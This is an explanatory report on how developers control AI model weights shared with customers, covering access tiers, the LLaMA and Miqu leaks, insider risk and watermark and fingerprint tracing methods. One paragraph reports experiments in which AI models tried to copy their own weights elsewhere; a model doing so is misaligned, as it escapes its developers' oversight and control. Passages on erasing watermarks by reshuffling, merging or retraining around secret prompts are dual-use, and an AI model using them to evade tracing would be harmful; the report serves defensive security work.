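# Controlling AI model weights after they reach customers: watermarks, access tiers and leak response

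## What does a developer give up when it hands over a model's weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Sometimes a developer gives the weights to a limited group and expects the group not to share them. The group may be early-access customers (companies that get a model under contract before or instead of a public release), researchers approved by the developer, or a government laboratory. Weights have leaked from such groups before, including those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. Developers and researchers have devised measures against leaks, including hidden marks in each copy, deliberately weakened copies, hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights,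 contracts, and takedown requests after a leak.

### What is in the file

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. In a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word. That software is widely available, but the weights are expensive to produce. The report estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips therefore has more or less the whole product.

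A large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. The company Thinking Machines published the 975 billion weights of its Inkling model in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). At 16 bits per weight, a common format, they take up just under two terabytes. When OpenAI supplied its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a company representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Keating's Vox story *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

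The largest models are harder to run than to copy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, at least at first.

### Querying a model and holding it

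Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and gets back only the answer, so the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Everything the developer can do about misuse depends on hosting the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists the measures available to a developer that hosts a model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. None of these measures work on a copy of the weights that a customer has downloaded. The developer can still apply them to everyone who uses the API, so it loses little control by delivering the weights to one customer, as long as that customer behaves.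 If the customer's copy leaks, however, anyone the developer has banned from the API can use the copy instead.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also note that hosted models commonly sit behind filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can ship the filters with the weights, but whoever has the weights can choose not to run them.

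Customers still have decent reasons to ask for weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) mentions that organisations want to adapt a model to their proprietary data and run it on infrastructure they control. Tse and colleagues add that some sites lack a reliable internet connection and some data must stay on the premises. Some safety research also requires looking at the weights directly, because an API returns only the model's outputs.

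Some of the demand for weights can be met without handing them over. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay with the provider. The company thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness and still lets the provider monitor use and revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't work for customers whose data isn't allowed to leave their premises.

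### What a holder can do to the file

Three operations come up constantly in what follows, and all three are routine engineering.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a file to about a quarter of its size, so a model of Inkling's scale would shrink from nearly two terabytes to about 490 gigabytes. The rounding loses some precision, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. People quantize models because the smaller versions run on cheaper hardware.

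Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, usually with far fewer examples than the original training. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training and that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken it by accident. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

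Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages each weight across the models, which must have the same structure. It works best when they were derived from the same original model. Someone might merge a model tuned for coding with one tuned for medicine to try to get both skills. Two customers with slightly different copies of the same model can also merge them, which blurs the differences between the copies. This is called collusion when they do it to hide which of them leaked the model.

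A customer who quantizes a model to save money may damage a hidden watermark without knowing it exists. Watermarks therefore have to withstand normal use as well as deliberate attempts to remove or damage them.

### Who can copy the file

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Its list goes straight from fine-tuning over an API to weights that are available for download. The arrangements in between, in which particular customers hold the weights under some restriction, have no row of their own, although Tse and colleagues do mention gated and researcher-only access as intermediate points. With those arrangements put back, and in descending order of the developer's control, the tiers look like this:

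| Tier | Who can copy the file | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The developer's staff, and possibly its cloud provider's | Log, refuse, update, revoke |
| Weights inside protected hardware on the customer's premises | By design, nobody at the customer | Withhold the decryption key |
| Contract-bound copy | Anyone at the customer who can read the disk | End the contract, sue |
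| Gated release | Every approved applicant | Turn down new applicants, stop further downloads |
| Public download | Anyone | Publish a newer version, ask websites to remove the file |

Protected hardware relies on confidential computing, which uses chips that keep code and data encrypted in memory and are meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading them. Before the developer sends the key, the hardware must prove what software it is running, a step called attestation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), an early survey of release methods, already described schemes that tie a model to a secret key or a trusted device. Demand for models on the customer's own site has since reached the largest developers. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported one such offering on December 2, 2026. A server's location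 doesn't determine the access tier. If an administrator at the customer can read the weights off the disk, the customer has a contract-bound copy, regardless of how the product is marketed.

The best-known delivery of model weights to a government body is probably the one to Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use Venado. On a system like this, permission to use the model is separate from the ability to copy it. Hundreds of scientists can send the model questions without access to the file that contains its weights, while the few people who administer the machine may be able to read that file. Keeping this second group small gives the developer considerable protection even without special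 technology.

A gated release gives a developer only limited control over a model's weights. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, an author can require users to request access, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes both manual and automatic approval. The author can see a complete list of accepted users and reject any of them at any time. Rejection prevents further downloads from the page but doesn't affect copies the user already has. Every user downloads the same file, so if the model leaks, the author can't tell from the leaked copy which user was responsible.

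Models often pass through several tiers of access. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer narrow access. A leak at any earlier tier skips the remaining steps and makes the weights public.

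### Why public releases are a different case

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or re-uploaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Two of them are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use.

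Tracing fails because everyone downloads an identical file and has permission to have it, so there is no leaker to find. A developer may still be able to show that another company's product is derived from its model, which is useful in a licensing dispute, but that doesn't identify who passed the model on.

In a limited release, by contrast, the developer knows who the recipients are and can give each of them a slightly different file, and a copy that turns up anywhere else is evidence that something went wrong. The developer also still has something to protect, even if only for a while. Thinking Machines argues for staged release, saying that early access lets defenders find and patch weaknesses before everyone else has the model. A developer following that plan may need to keep a file from leaking for three months, in which case a measure that only delays a leak would be worth paying for.

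### Two things called a watermark

The word "watermark" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A text watermark is a slight, deliberate bias in a model's choice of words that a detector can pick up, which helps show whether a machine wrote a passage. A weight watermark is a signal that the developer builds into the weights themselves, which helps show where a file came from. Solaiman's survey covered both uses in one paragraph.

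The two kinds of watermark also fail in different ways. A developer that hosts its model can add the text watermark as the model writes, but anyone running the weights themselves can skip that step. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the word bias into the weights. This makes the terminology more confusing, because the signal is then in the weights but is still meant to label text. It doesn't help identify who leaked the file unless each customer's copy has a different bias. Tse and colleagues consider both kinds of watermark removable with some effort but still useful.

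### Four aims under one word

"Control" over weights can mean at least four things, and a measure that achieves one of them may do nothing for the rest.

A developer may want to prevent copying altogether by using protected hardware, which is meant to let the customer use the model without ever getting a readable file. Or it may accept that the file could leak and try to make a copy less valuable, for instance by supplying a quantized version and keeping the better one to itself. Honest customers then get the worse model too.

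A watermark can help trace a leak, but even a perfect one doesn't stop a thief from running the model. It helps only after a leak, or beforehand if recipients know about it and fear being caught. It also identifies only the customer whose copy leaked. If one of the customer's forty employees copied the file, someone still has to work out which one, and if hackers stole it from the customer's network, the watermark will identify the customer rather than the hackers.

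Finally, a developer may try to limit the spread of a copy that is already out by sending takedown requests, threatening legal action or appealing to whoever is hosting it. Speed probably matters most, since each download creates another copy to track down.

### Careless and determined insiders

How well each measure works depends on whom it has to work against, so this report tests each one against two kinds of people with legitimate access. A careless insider leaks the weights through enthusiasm, error or neglect and doesn't try to hide where the copy came from. This might be an engineer who sends the file to a friend or leaves it in a storage folder that turns out to be public. A determined insider means to leak or misuse the weights and tries to avoid being stopped or traced. This person may assume that the file carries a watermark, fine-tune the model to try to remove it, look for a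 second copy to merge with the first, and upload the result anonymously.

Even a careless leaker could erase a fragile watermark without meaning to, because someone who wants to share a two-terabyte model will quite likely quantize it first to make the upload manageable.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse published weights into four levels: ordinary users who modify nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. A company that gets early access to a frontier model is likely to employ people from at least the second level. Tse and colleagues also stress that a capable group can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for people who could never have done the work themselves. Similarly, once one skilled person removes a watermark and shares the result, everyone who downloads that version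 gets an unmarked copy.

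## What has happened to weights that were given to a limited group?

Most of what the public knows about weights given to a limited group comes from two leaks. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights on the message board 4chan, a week after Meta began offering them to researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers put a Mistral model online. Neither company had guarded its model very closely or said much publicly about how it leaked.

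### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced a gated release of LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights, and Meta wanted researchers who couldn't afford to train such a model to be able to study one. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academics, industry research laboratories, and people affiliated with government and civil society organisations. Meta would decide case by case, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use.

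Little is on record about how the files reached the people Meta approved. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who later helped spread the model, posted the transcript of a press interview under his username, shawwn. When asked whether he had got LLaMA from 4chan, he said he had downloaded it "from Facebook, actually". This suggests Meta served the files as an ordinary download, which would have left each recipient with a readable copy on their own disk.

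The weights leaked as a torrent, which has no central server to shut down because downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the 4chan post to March 3. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it a day earlier, to Thursday, and gives the poster's handle as "llamanon". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone then filed a request on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, asking the company to add the torrent link. The request was surely meant to mock the application process, as Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* concluded.

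The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the copy Meta was distributing and told The Verge that they matched. Meta probably gave everyone the same file, because copies marked differently for each recipient should not have matched under a careful comparison. Its download records would therefore have led only to a list of everyone it had approved.

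Meta never gave a clear account of what had happened. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's authenticity or origin, but it did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta conceded in a statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This could refer to an applicant who lied to get approved, an approved researcher who passed the files on, or the people downloading the torrent. On the Monday after the leak, the company said it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers (Nellis, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, Reuters). Meanwhile, it was sending takedown requests to websites that hosted copies.

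Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to keep the model from spreading (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. In their view, Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. Without the number of approved researchers, it's hard to say whether the model leaked because Meta approved the wrong person or because it approved so many people that one of them was bound to leak it.

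Sella Nevo, who led a large study of weight security at the research organisation RAND, leans towards the second explanation. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview, he said that Meta gave LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to publish it anyway. He didn't give a source, and Meta's announcement describes stricter access. Still, Meta did publish the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

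Press coverage at the time identified the leaker only by a 4chan handle. The leaker deliberately shared a restricted model, anonymously and through a channel that is hard to shut down, which suggests a determined insider, if they had legitimate access. But they don't seem to have disguised the file, since it still matched the official one. A per-recipient mark might well have identified them, provided they didn't know to look for it.

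LLaMA spread quickly. *Runaway LLaMA*, a short account of the aftermath, describes users putting copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and the programmer Simon Willison running the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Some people still respected the restrictions. A Stanford team that had built Alpaca on top of LLaMA withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that this left Meta "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

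### Miqu, 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a Hugging Face account called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b, with notes telling users to format their prompts as they would for a model from Mistral, a French AI company. The same day, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files. According to VentureBeat, people who tried the model found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

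Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. This was somewhat plausible because the company had first released an earlier model, Mixtral, as a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation on January 31 when he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on X. He described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)" and the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. It finished the main stage of that training on the day it released its first public model, in September 2023. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee.

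Within about three days of the upload, Mistral knew, or believed it knew, that the copy came from a customer's employee. The watermark may have revealed this, but Mensch mentioned it only in passing and did not say that it had led Mistral to the source. The company could have found out in other ways. It might have given that version to only one or two customers, the customer might have recognised the model and called, or the employee might have admitted it.

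Mensch also didn't say what kind of watermark it was. If every early-access customer received the same mark, it would have shown that the file came from Mistral but not which customer leaked it. If it was a text watermark, it might have had nothing to do with tracing leaks. Miqu establishes only that a company said it had marked a copy and that it soon had an explanation for the leak.

It isn't certain who quantized the file either. Mensch commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution". In the discussion that followed, preserved in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantizing the model, and another replied that Mistral itself had shared a quantized version with some partners. The second user may be right, and Mensch's wording is compatible with that claim, but neither user gave any evidence.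 If Mistral did supply the quantized model, the watermark didn't have to survive quantization by the leaker, and the case is no evidence that it could have. Other users soon converted the file back to 16 bits.

Miqu fits the careless insider well. The uploader stayed anonymous but made little effort to hide where the model came from. The prompt format pointed to Mistral, and so did the name, if Labonne's guess was right. Someone trying to protect themselves would have left out both clues. But "over-enthusiastic" was Mensch's word, and he had a customer relationship to protect, so he would probably have described a deliberate leak in much the same way.

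### Break-ins, early uploads and borrowed access

Weights have also leaked from the companies that developed them. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated images, and the weights of its image model were soon circulating as a torrent. NovelAI had served the model from its own machines, so there were no customers' copies to mark or recipients to vet, and only better security at the company could have helped.

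The leak of Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 in the summer of 2023 looks more like the LLaMA leak. The company let researchers apply for the weights, and within weeks copies were circulating outside that group. A recipient most likely leaked them. Stability AI published version 1.0 at the end of July, so the leak gave people an unfinished version a few weeks before the finished one came out.

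Some leaks happen shortly before a model's public release, when the developer has little left to lose. A torrent of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared in July 2024, about a day before Meta published the model. In August 2025, people noticed what seemed to be OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Hugging Face a few days before their release. They seem to have copied configuration files, which describe a model's structure, rather than the weights. The gpt-oss leak looks like carelessness in preparing the launch. The source of the Llama torrent is less clear.

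An incident in April 2026 involved access to a model rather than its weights. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems. There was no suggestion that anyone had copied the weights. Anthropic could cut the group off once it found how they were getting in, as long as the model ran on machines it controlled.

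The other claim from 2026 is less credible. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face account called burner22 offered what it called a half-trained version of Anthropic's next large model. It described 772 files totalling about 7.7 terabytes. That size is plausible for a model of the stated 14 trillion weights at roughly 4 bits each, but someone inventing a model could have calculated it too. Outsiders can't compare the files with an official copy, as Di Ferrante could with the leaked LLaMA, because the model is unreleased. Even if the upload were genuine, it would suggest that someone stole the model from the developer's training systems, since a company would have little reason to give customers an unfinished model.

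### Limited releases without a known leak

In May 2022, before LLaMA, Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, a language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3, to researchers who applied for them. After LLaMA leaked, Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. If that is correct, researchers had had access to OPT-175B for about ten months without a public leak when LLaMA leaked.

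OPT-175B's weights may have stayed within the approved group because few outsiders had a use for them, rather than because access was restricted. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, and running it required a cluster of expensive chips. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version ran on a single chip, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, so hobbyists had much more reason to want it. OPT-175B therefore gives limited reassurance that restricting access would contain a model more people want.

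AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, may be another example. Academics have been able to apply for its weights since November 2024. But if one biology laboratory quietly passed a copy to another, the leak would be unlikely to make the news, so the lack of reported leaks is even weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for a chatbot.

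OpenAI's arrangements were much tighter. In October 2023 the company said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. It later supplied o3 to Los Alamos. Neither arrangement appears to have led to a public leak. Each involved a single large institution with professional security staff and a lot to lose, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with forty customers of mixed size.

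### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

The public cases can't be used to calculate how often limited releases leak, because nobody knows how many leaks or limited releases there have been.

The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because someone posted the weights publicly. An engineer who copies a model to a server at home, or sells it to a competitor, leaves nothing for the public to find. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) notes that known attacks are only a subset of those taking place. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the study said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were describing government hackers rather than customers' employees, but someone who steals a model to use it has the same reason to keep quiet.

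Limited releases that didn't leak are just as hard to count, because companies often keep early-access contracts confidential and uneventful ones don't make the news. Two leaks, for example, would be a rate of 20% if there had been ten limited releases, but 0.5% if there had been four hundred. The public record doesn't rule out either rate.

Counting only the releases known to have gone well doesn't help much. Even if every leak comes to light, five releases without one can't rule out a leak rate as high as 45% by the usual statistical standard, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance that all five held.

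The known cases are also an uncertain guide to future models. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that LLaMA and Miqu did not worry him much, because the companies hadn't treated either model as critical to protect. Guarding weights more carefully should reduce leaks, but a developer that does so probably has a more valuable model, which people have a stronger motive to take. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

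RAND, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu, counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recalled. The cases show that recipients do leak weights, and can do so within days of the first delivery, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How insiders get weights out

Without a known leak rate, a developer has to consider how weights could leak. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The experts disagreed about many of these, but largely agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk that deserved significant effort.

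RAND was mainly concerned with developers protecting their own systems, but two items on its list apply directly to early-access customers. One is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Each delivery of weights to a customer creates another copy, and there's a fair chance that the customer's security is worse than the developer's. The other is outside companies with access to information. In RAND's example, attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. A customer holding weights is in much the same position as that subcontractor.

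RAND describes how an outsider might bribe or threaten an employee, or train someone to get hired into a sensitive job. The recruiter can hide who they work for and tailor their story to the target. An employee who thinks their company should be more transparent, for example, might respond to an appeal to transparency. Many AI engineers sincerely believe that models should be open, so it seems easy to make such an appeal persuasive to them.

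RAND also describes recruiters who persuade someone to copy a file by making it seem a minor matter, then threaten to expose them unless they keep cooperating. A careless insider can in this way become a determined one, backed by someone else's money and expertise. Nobody could tell from an anonymous upload like Miqu whether someone had encouraged it.

RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits rather than bad intent. It cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equivalent to nineteen copies of a model the size of Inkling. Encrypting the weights, or never giving employees a readable copy, would do more than a watermark to prevent this kind of accident.

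RAND sorts attackers into five levels of capability and puts insiders in the third, alongside cybercrime syndicates. Nevo explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview. An insider may have little money and no hacking skill, but starts with access that a syndicate would have to break in to get. Either way, the attacker is past the first line of defence, so many of the same protections apply and defending against them costs roughly the same.

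Later work has widened the idea of an insider to include AI models. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that models working inside government agencies now meet the US government's definition, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" by someone with authorised access. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights to another location, and models also make ordinary mistakes that could expose restricted information. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in a contrived test doesn't show what a model will do in real use. But if a customer lets AI agents administer the servers that hold a developer's weights, the agents can read the file too, and no contract or threat of dismissal will deter them.

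Weights have one advantage over other secrets because leaking them requires moving a very large file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the 2024 study to the know-how behind AI systems, points out that some insights can escape through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Nobody can leak two terabytes that way, and a customer that monitors its network for huge transfers has some chance of noticing one. The chance is smaller if someone carries the weights out on a drive.

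The number of people who can read the file may be the biggest factor in whether it leaks. After the Mythos incident, David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, a value made up for illustration, and 50 people at each of 40 customers have access, the chance of a leak is about 86%. If only three administrators at each customer have access, it falls to about 11%.

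In practice, one person's chance of leaking the weights isn't independent of another's, and nobody knows *p*, which must vary a great deal between a bored contractor and a vetted administrator. But a developer can reduce the risk without knowing *p* by giving fewer people access to the weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so most customers should be able to query a model without being able to copy it, as is possible at Los Alamos. This lowers the risk from both careless and determined insiders, though the few administrators who still have access are the people best placed to copy the file without anyone noticing.

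## How can a copy be marked so that it identifies the customer who received it?

To trace a leaked file to one customer, a developer has to give each customer a slightly different copy and record who received which one. The differences have to be small enough not to harm the model's performance, but distinctive enough for the developer to recognise later.

A developer that has the leaked file can look for a weight watermark, but one that can only send prompts to a running copy needs a fingerprint, a secret prompt that the copy answers in an unusual way. LLaMA and Miqu appeared online as files, so either kind of mark could in principle have identified the source. If a competitor ran a stolen model behind its own API, the developer would have to rely on fingerprints, at least until a court made the competitor disclose the weights.

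Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. For example, *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) reserves "watermark" for marks in generated text, and argues that a method whose inventors call it a watermark for weights is really a fingerprint.

### Reading a mark from the file

A neural network can store the same function in many ways. If someone reorders the units inside a layer and rearranges the connected weights to match, the file changes but every output stays the same. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses such changes to sign copies. The developer might choose 16 possible orderings for each layer, so that each layer's ordering encodes a four-bit number. A model with 32 layers then carries 128 bits, far more than a developer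 needs to give each customer a different number. To read the signature, the developer compares the leaked file with the original and works out which ordering each layer has.

Shuffling the layers adds the signature without reducing the model's quality, so a recipient who knows the method can shuffle them again to erase it, also without reducing quality. Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), points out that the developer would then know only that the copy was unauthorised. The method is therefore much better suited to identifying a careless insider than a determined one.

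*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark a copy by changing its weights without retraining. The method changes the embedding table, which converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a row of numbers. For each customer, it selects 50 secret positions in the table and adjusts the numbers there to satisfy an equation. The equation combines the customer's secret key with quantities that stay the same when the model's weights are reordered or rescaled.

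To test a leaked file, the developer checks how closely the equation holds at each of the 50 positions with a given customer's key, and compares that with the results for random keys. A position counts as a match if the customer's key ranks in the best 20%. A wrong key would match at about 10 positions by chance. If the developer requires at least 30 matches, and the positions behave independently, a wrong key has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of passing. With 100,000 customers to check, the chance that any wrong key passes is about 0.007%. The marks barely changed the average score of Meta's Llama3-8B across ten benchmarks.

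### Planting answers in a model

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to read a copy's mark without access to its weights file. Each fingerprint is a prompt paired with the answer the marked model should give, and one copy can hold thousands of them.

The prompts have to look ordinary. A model can memorise strings of random words with little effect on its other behaviour, but whoever runs a stolen copy can refuse prompts that look like gibberish. Nasery and colleagues therefore take one of the 10,000 most common English words and have a language model write a sentence that starts with it, using a setting that favours likely wording. One of the resulting prompts is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role".

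Choosing the answer is harder. A likely answer would prove nothing, because other models would give it too. A random answer is distinctive, but training the model to give it changes the weights a lot and lowers the model's general quality. Nasery and colleagues choose an answer between these extremes, using a method they call perinucleus sampling. They rank every possible next token by the probability the model assigns it and go down the list until the tokens they have passed account for 80% of the total. Then they pick one of the next three at random.

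For the protein sentence, the planted answer begins "as enzymes in the body", where most models would probably start with "in". The answer still makes sense, and few readers would suspect anything. On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4%.

Nasery and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the pairs and protect its quality in two ways. After every training step, they average the new weights with the original ones, counting the original weights three times as heavily as the new ones. A quarter of the training data is also ordinary text generated by the original model, which keeps the model close to its usual behaviour.

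They compared these choices by planting 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights:

| Answers | Averaging and mixing | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 |

The choice of answer alone helped slightly more than both precautions together, but the precautions make the fingerprints easier for later training to erase. With the full method, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in the same model with little loss of utility, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. Three other models lost around 5% of their benchmark scores.

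### How many matches count as evidence

An unmarked model will sometimes give a planted answer by chance. Nasery and colleagues put a limit on how often this could lead a developer to claim a model wrongly:

FPR ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the probability that an unmarked model passes the test. *M* is the number of fingerprints the developer tries, *m* is the number of matches it requires, and *k* is the number of candidate tokens it drew each answer from. In the method above, *k* is three. The formula applies when *m* is larger than *M*/*k*.

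The developer picks one of the *k* candidates at random for each prompt, so a model that never trained on the pairs has no information about the choice and matches it with a probability of at most 1/*k*. Over *M* prompts, it should get at most *M*/*k* matches on average. The rest of the formula is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the probability that a count of independent chance events exceeds its average by a given amount.

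Suppose the developer tries 10 fingerprints with *k* = 3 and gets 6 matches. Chance would give at most 3.33 on average, so the excess is 2.67 and the bound is exp(−0.2 × 7.11), or about 0.24. That is too weak to justify accusing a customer. If the developer tries 100 and gets 60 matches, the proportion is the same, but the bound falls to exp(−14.2), or about 7 in 10 million. This is the main reason to put so many fingerprints in one model.

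The bound of 0.24 for six matches in ten is pessimistic. Even if an unmarked model matched a third of the time, its exact chance of six or more matches in ten would be about 8%. In practice, Nasery and colleagues found that most unmarked public models gave most planted answers a probability well below 0.1. Even at 0.1, the chance of six or more matches in ten is about 1 in 7,000. A developer can also strengthen the guarantee by drawing from more candidates. With *k* = 10, the bound falls to 0.007, and the model's benchmark scores stayed roughly flat up to that value of *k*.

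Tracing a leak requires a stricter standard than proving ownership, because the developer checks the suspect copy against every customer's fingerprints and each check could produce a false match. With 40 customers and 60 matches required out of 100, the chance of wrongly implicating any customer is still below 3 in 100,000.

### Why a fingerprint is good for one use

When a developer queries someone else's service, the operator can record the prompts. If the developer later presents its evidence, the operator learns which of those prompts were secret. The operator can then retrain the model to give random answers to those prompts, ignore them, or send them to a different model, according to *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023). Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint is useless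 after one test.

On that assumption, a model with 24,576 fingerprints allows about 245 tests of 100 prompts each, while one with 100 fingerprints allows only one. The developer can run more tests by sending prompts one at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, as Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González propose.

A leak like Miqu is easier to handle because the developer can download the file and query it on its own machines. This reveals nothing to others until the developer has to convince someone else of what it found.

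### Proving that the developer planted the answer

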